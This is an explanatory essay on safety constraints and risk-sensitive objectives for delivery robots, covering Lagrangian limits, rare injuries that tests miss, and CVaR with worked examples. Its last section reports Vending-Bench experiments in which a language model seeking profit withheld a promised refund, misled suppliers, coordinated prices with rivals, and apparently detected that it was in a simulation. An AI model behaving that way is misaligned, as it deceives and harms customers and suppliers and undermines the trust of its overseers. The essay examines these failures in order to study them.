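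More recent work has applied the approach to larger models. *SafeVLA* (2025) used Lagrangian training on a model that controls a household robot as it finds and fetches objects in simulation. It cut the accumulated cost of unsafe actions by about 84% compared with the previous best method, with slightly higher task success. That figure measures the finished policy rather than the harm done while learning. OASIS, which also uses safety constraints, still had the 19.2% collision rate mentioned earlier, so setting a limit doesn't ensure that a robot can meet it in a difficult setting and still do its job.

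A policy that meets its collision limit in simulation may also exceed it on the street. CostNav's contact rate has not yet been checked against real streets, so a 1% rate in the simulator could correspond to 0.1% or 5% outside. A company could measure collisions on supervised real deliveries, then tighten the simulated limit if the real rate is higher.

### Disasters too rare to test for

If a robot causes a $1 million injury once in a million runs, the average cost is $1 per run, which would take most of the $1.19 margin calculated earlier. But Kim and colleagues test each method in 100 runs, and the chance of seeing the injury even once in that many runs is about 1 in 10,000.

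The test would almost always suggest that the cost is zero. But 100 runs without an injury show only that the true rate is probably below about 3%, and at that rate a $1 million injury would cost $30,000 per run. If the true rate were one injury per million runs, a company would need about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each making 25 deliveries a day, would take four months to complete that many runs and would probably injure someone in the process.

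The Lagrangian update has the same problem. With a limit of one serious injury per 10 million runs and batches of 1,000 runs, λ would stay at zero through nearly all of training. A single injury in a batch would then give a measured rate of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 times the limit.

Designers can stage rare events often in simulation. They might have children run out from behind parked cars in half of all training runs, then scale the results down to match how often this really happens. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of. On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* entry. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, says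 "there are millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong" and compares such failures to the cases that developers of self-driving cars have not yet modelled.

CostNav prices glass at $300 a pane, whether a shelter is empty or full of people. It counts the danger to anyone inside only if the robot hits them.

### Paying more attention to the worst runs

A 1% chance of losing $100 lowers average profit by the same amount as a certain loss of $1. A risk-sensitive objective gives more weight to bad outcomes. One common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst share of runs, such as the worst 5%.

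Suppose a fast policy earns $3 on 99% of runs and loses $100 on the other 1%, while a careful policy earns $2 on 99% and loses $20 on 1%.

| Policy | Average over all runs | Average over the worst 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | $1.97 | −$17.60 |
| Careful | $1.78 | −$2.40 |

The worst 5% of the fast policy's runs are the 1% that lose $100 and another 4% that earn $3, so its CVaR is (−1.00 + 0.12) ÷ 0.05 = −$17.60. A company that maximised average profit would choose the fast policy, and one that maximised CVaR would choose the careful one. Designers can also combine the two measures, for example by maximising average profit while keeping the CVaR above −$5.

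CVaR gives the one-in-a-million injury more weight as well. Its $1 average cost becomes $20 when the software averages over only the worst 5% of runs. But the estimate can include the injury only if it appears in the data. In 100 test runs, the worst 5% are five runs, probably with spilled food or a broken wheel, so the estimate would leave out the injury, just as the average would.

Using only the worst 5% of runs also slows learning, since the other 95% no longer contribute directly. The 5% cutoff is a judgment call: 1% would make the robot more cautious, and 20% would bring it closer to maximizing average profit. If CVaR is calculated from the operator's profits, it makes the robot careful to avoid runs that are bad for the operator. Blocking a wheelchair user costs the operator nothing, so runs where this happens can count among the best.

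Insurance replaces a rare $1 million loss with a steady premium, which at least makes the danger visible in the accounts. But if the premium doesn't depend on how the robot drives, subtracting it from every run doesn't reward safer driving. A premium based on the number of close passes would, though that number is also a proxy.

### Agents told to maximise profit

Experiments with language models show what can happen when an AI system pursues profit with few other instructions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run over many months. The models ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Many early failures were plain incompetence. Some models misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and a few got stuck on imagined problems and stopped running the business.

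More capable models made money, some by cheating. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, promised a customer a refund and then didn't send it. It also misled suppliers to get better prices and, in a version with several competing machines, coordinated prices with its rivals. Withholding the refund left the balance higher than paying it would have, and the score didn't count the customer's loss.

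These results apply only partly to a navigation policy. A policy that outputs a speed and a turning rate cannot promise a refund or write to a supplier, and it learns from rewards over millions of steps, whereas the language model was following an instruction. The model's outputs also suggested that it had detected the simulation, so it might treat real customers differently. But in both cases the objective has no term for the people harmed. A robot can learn to block a ramp, without understanding deception, if going around incurs a larger penalty.

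The comparison becomes closer if a company lets a language model run the business and a navigation policy drive the robots. The language model could send 10 robots past a school at closing time because those orders pay well. Each robot might stay within its collision limit while together they block the sidewalk, so the company would need to apply limits on crowding and obstruction to the model that assigns the orders.
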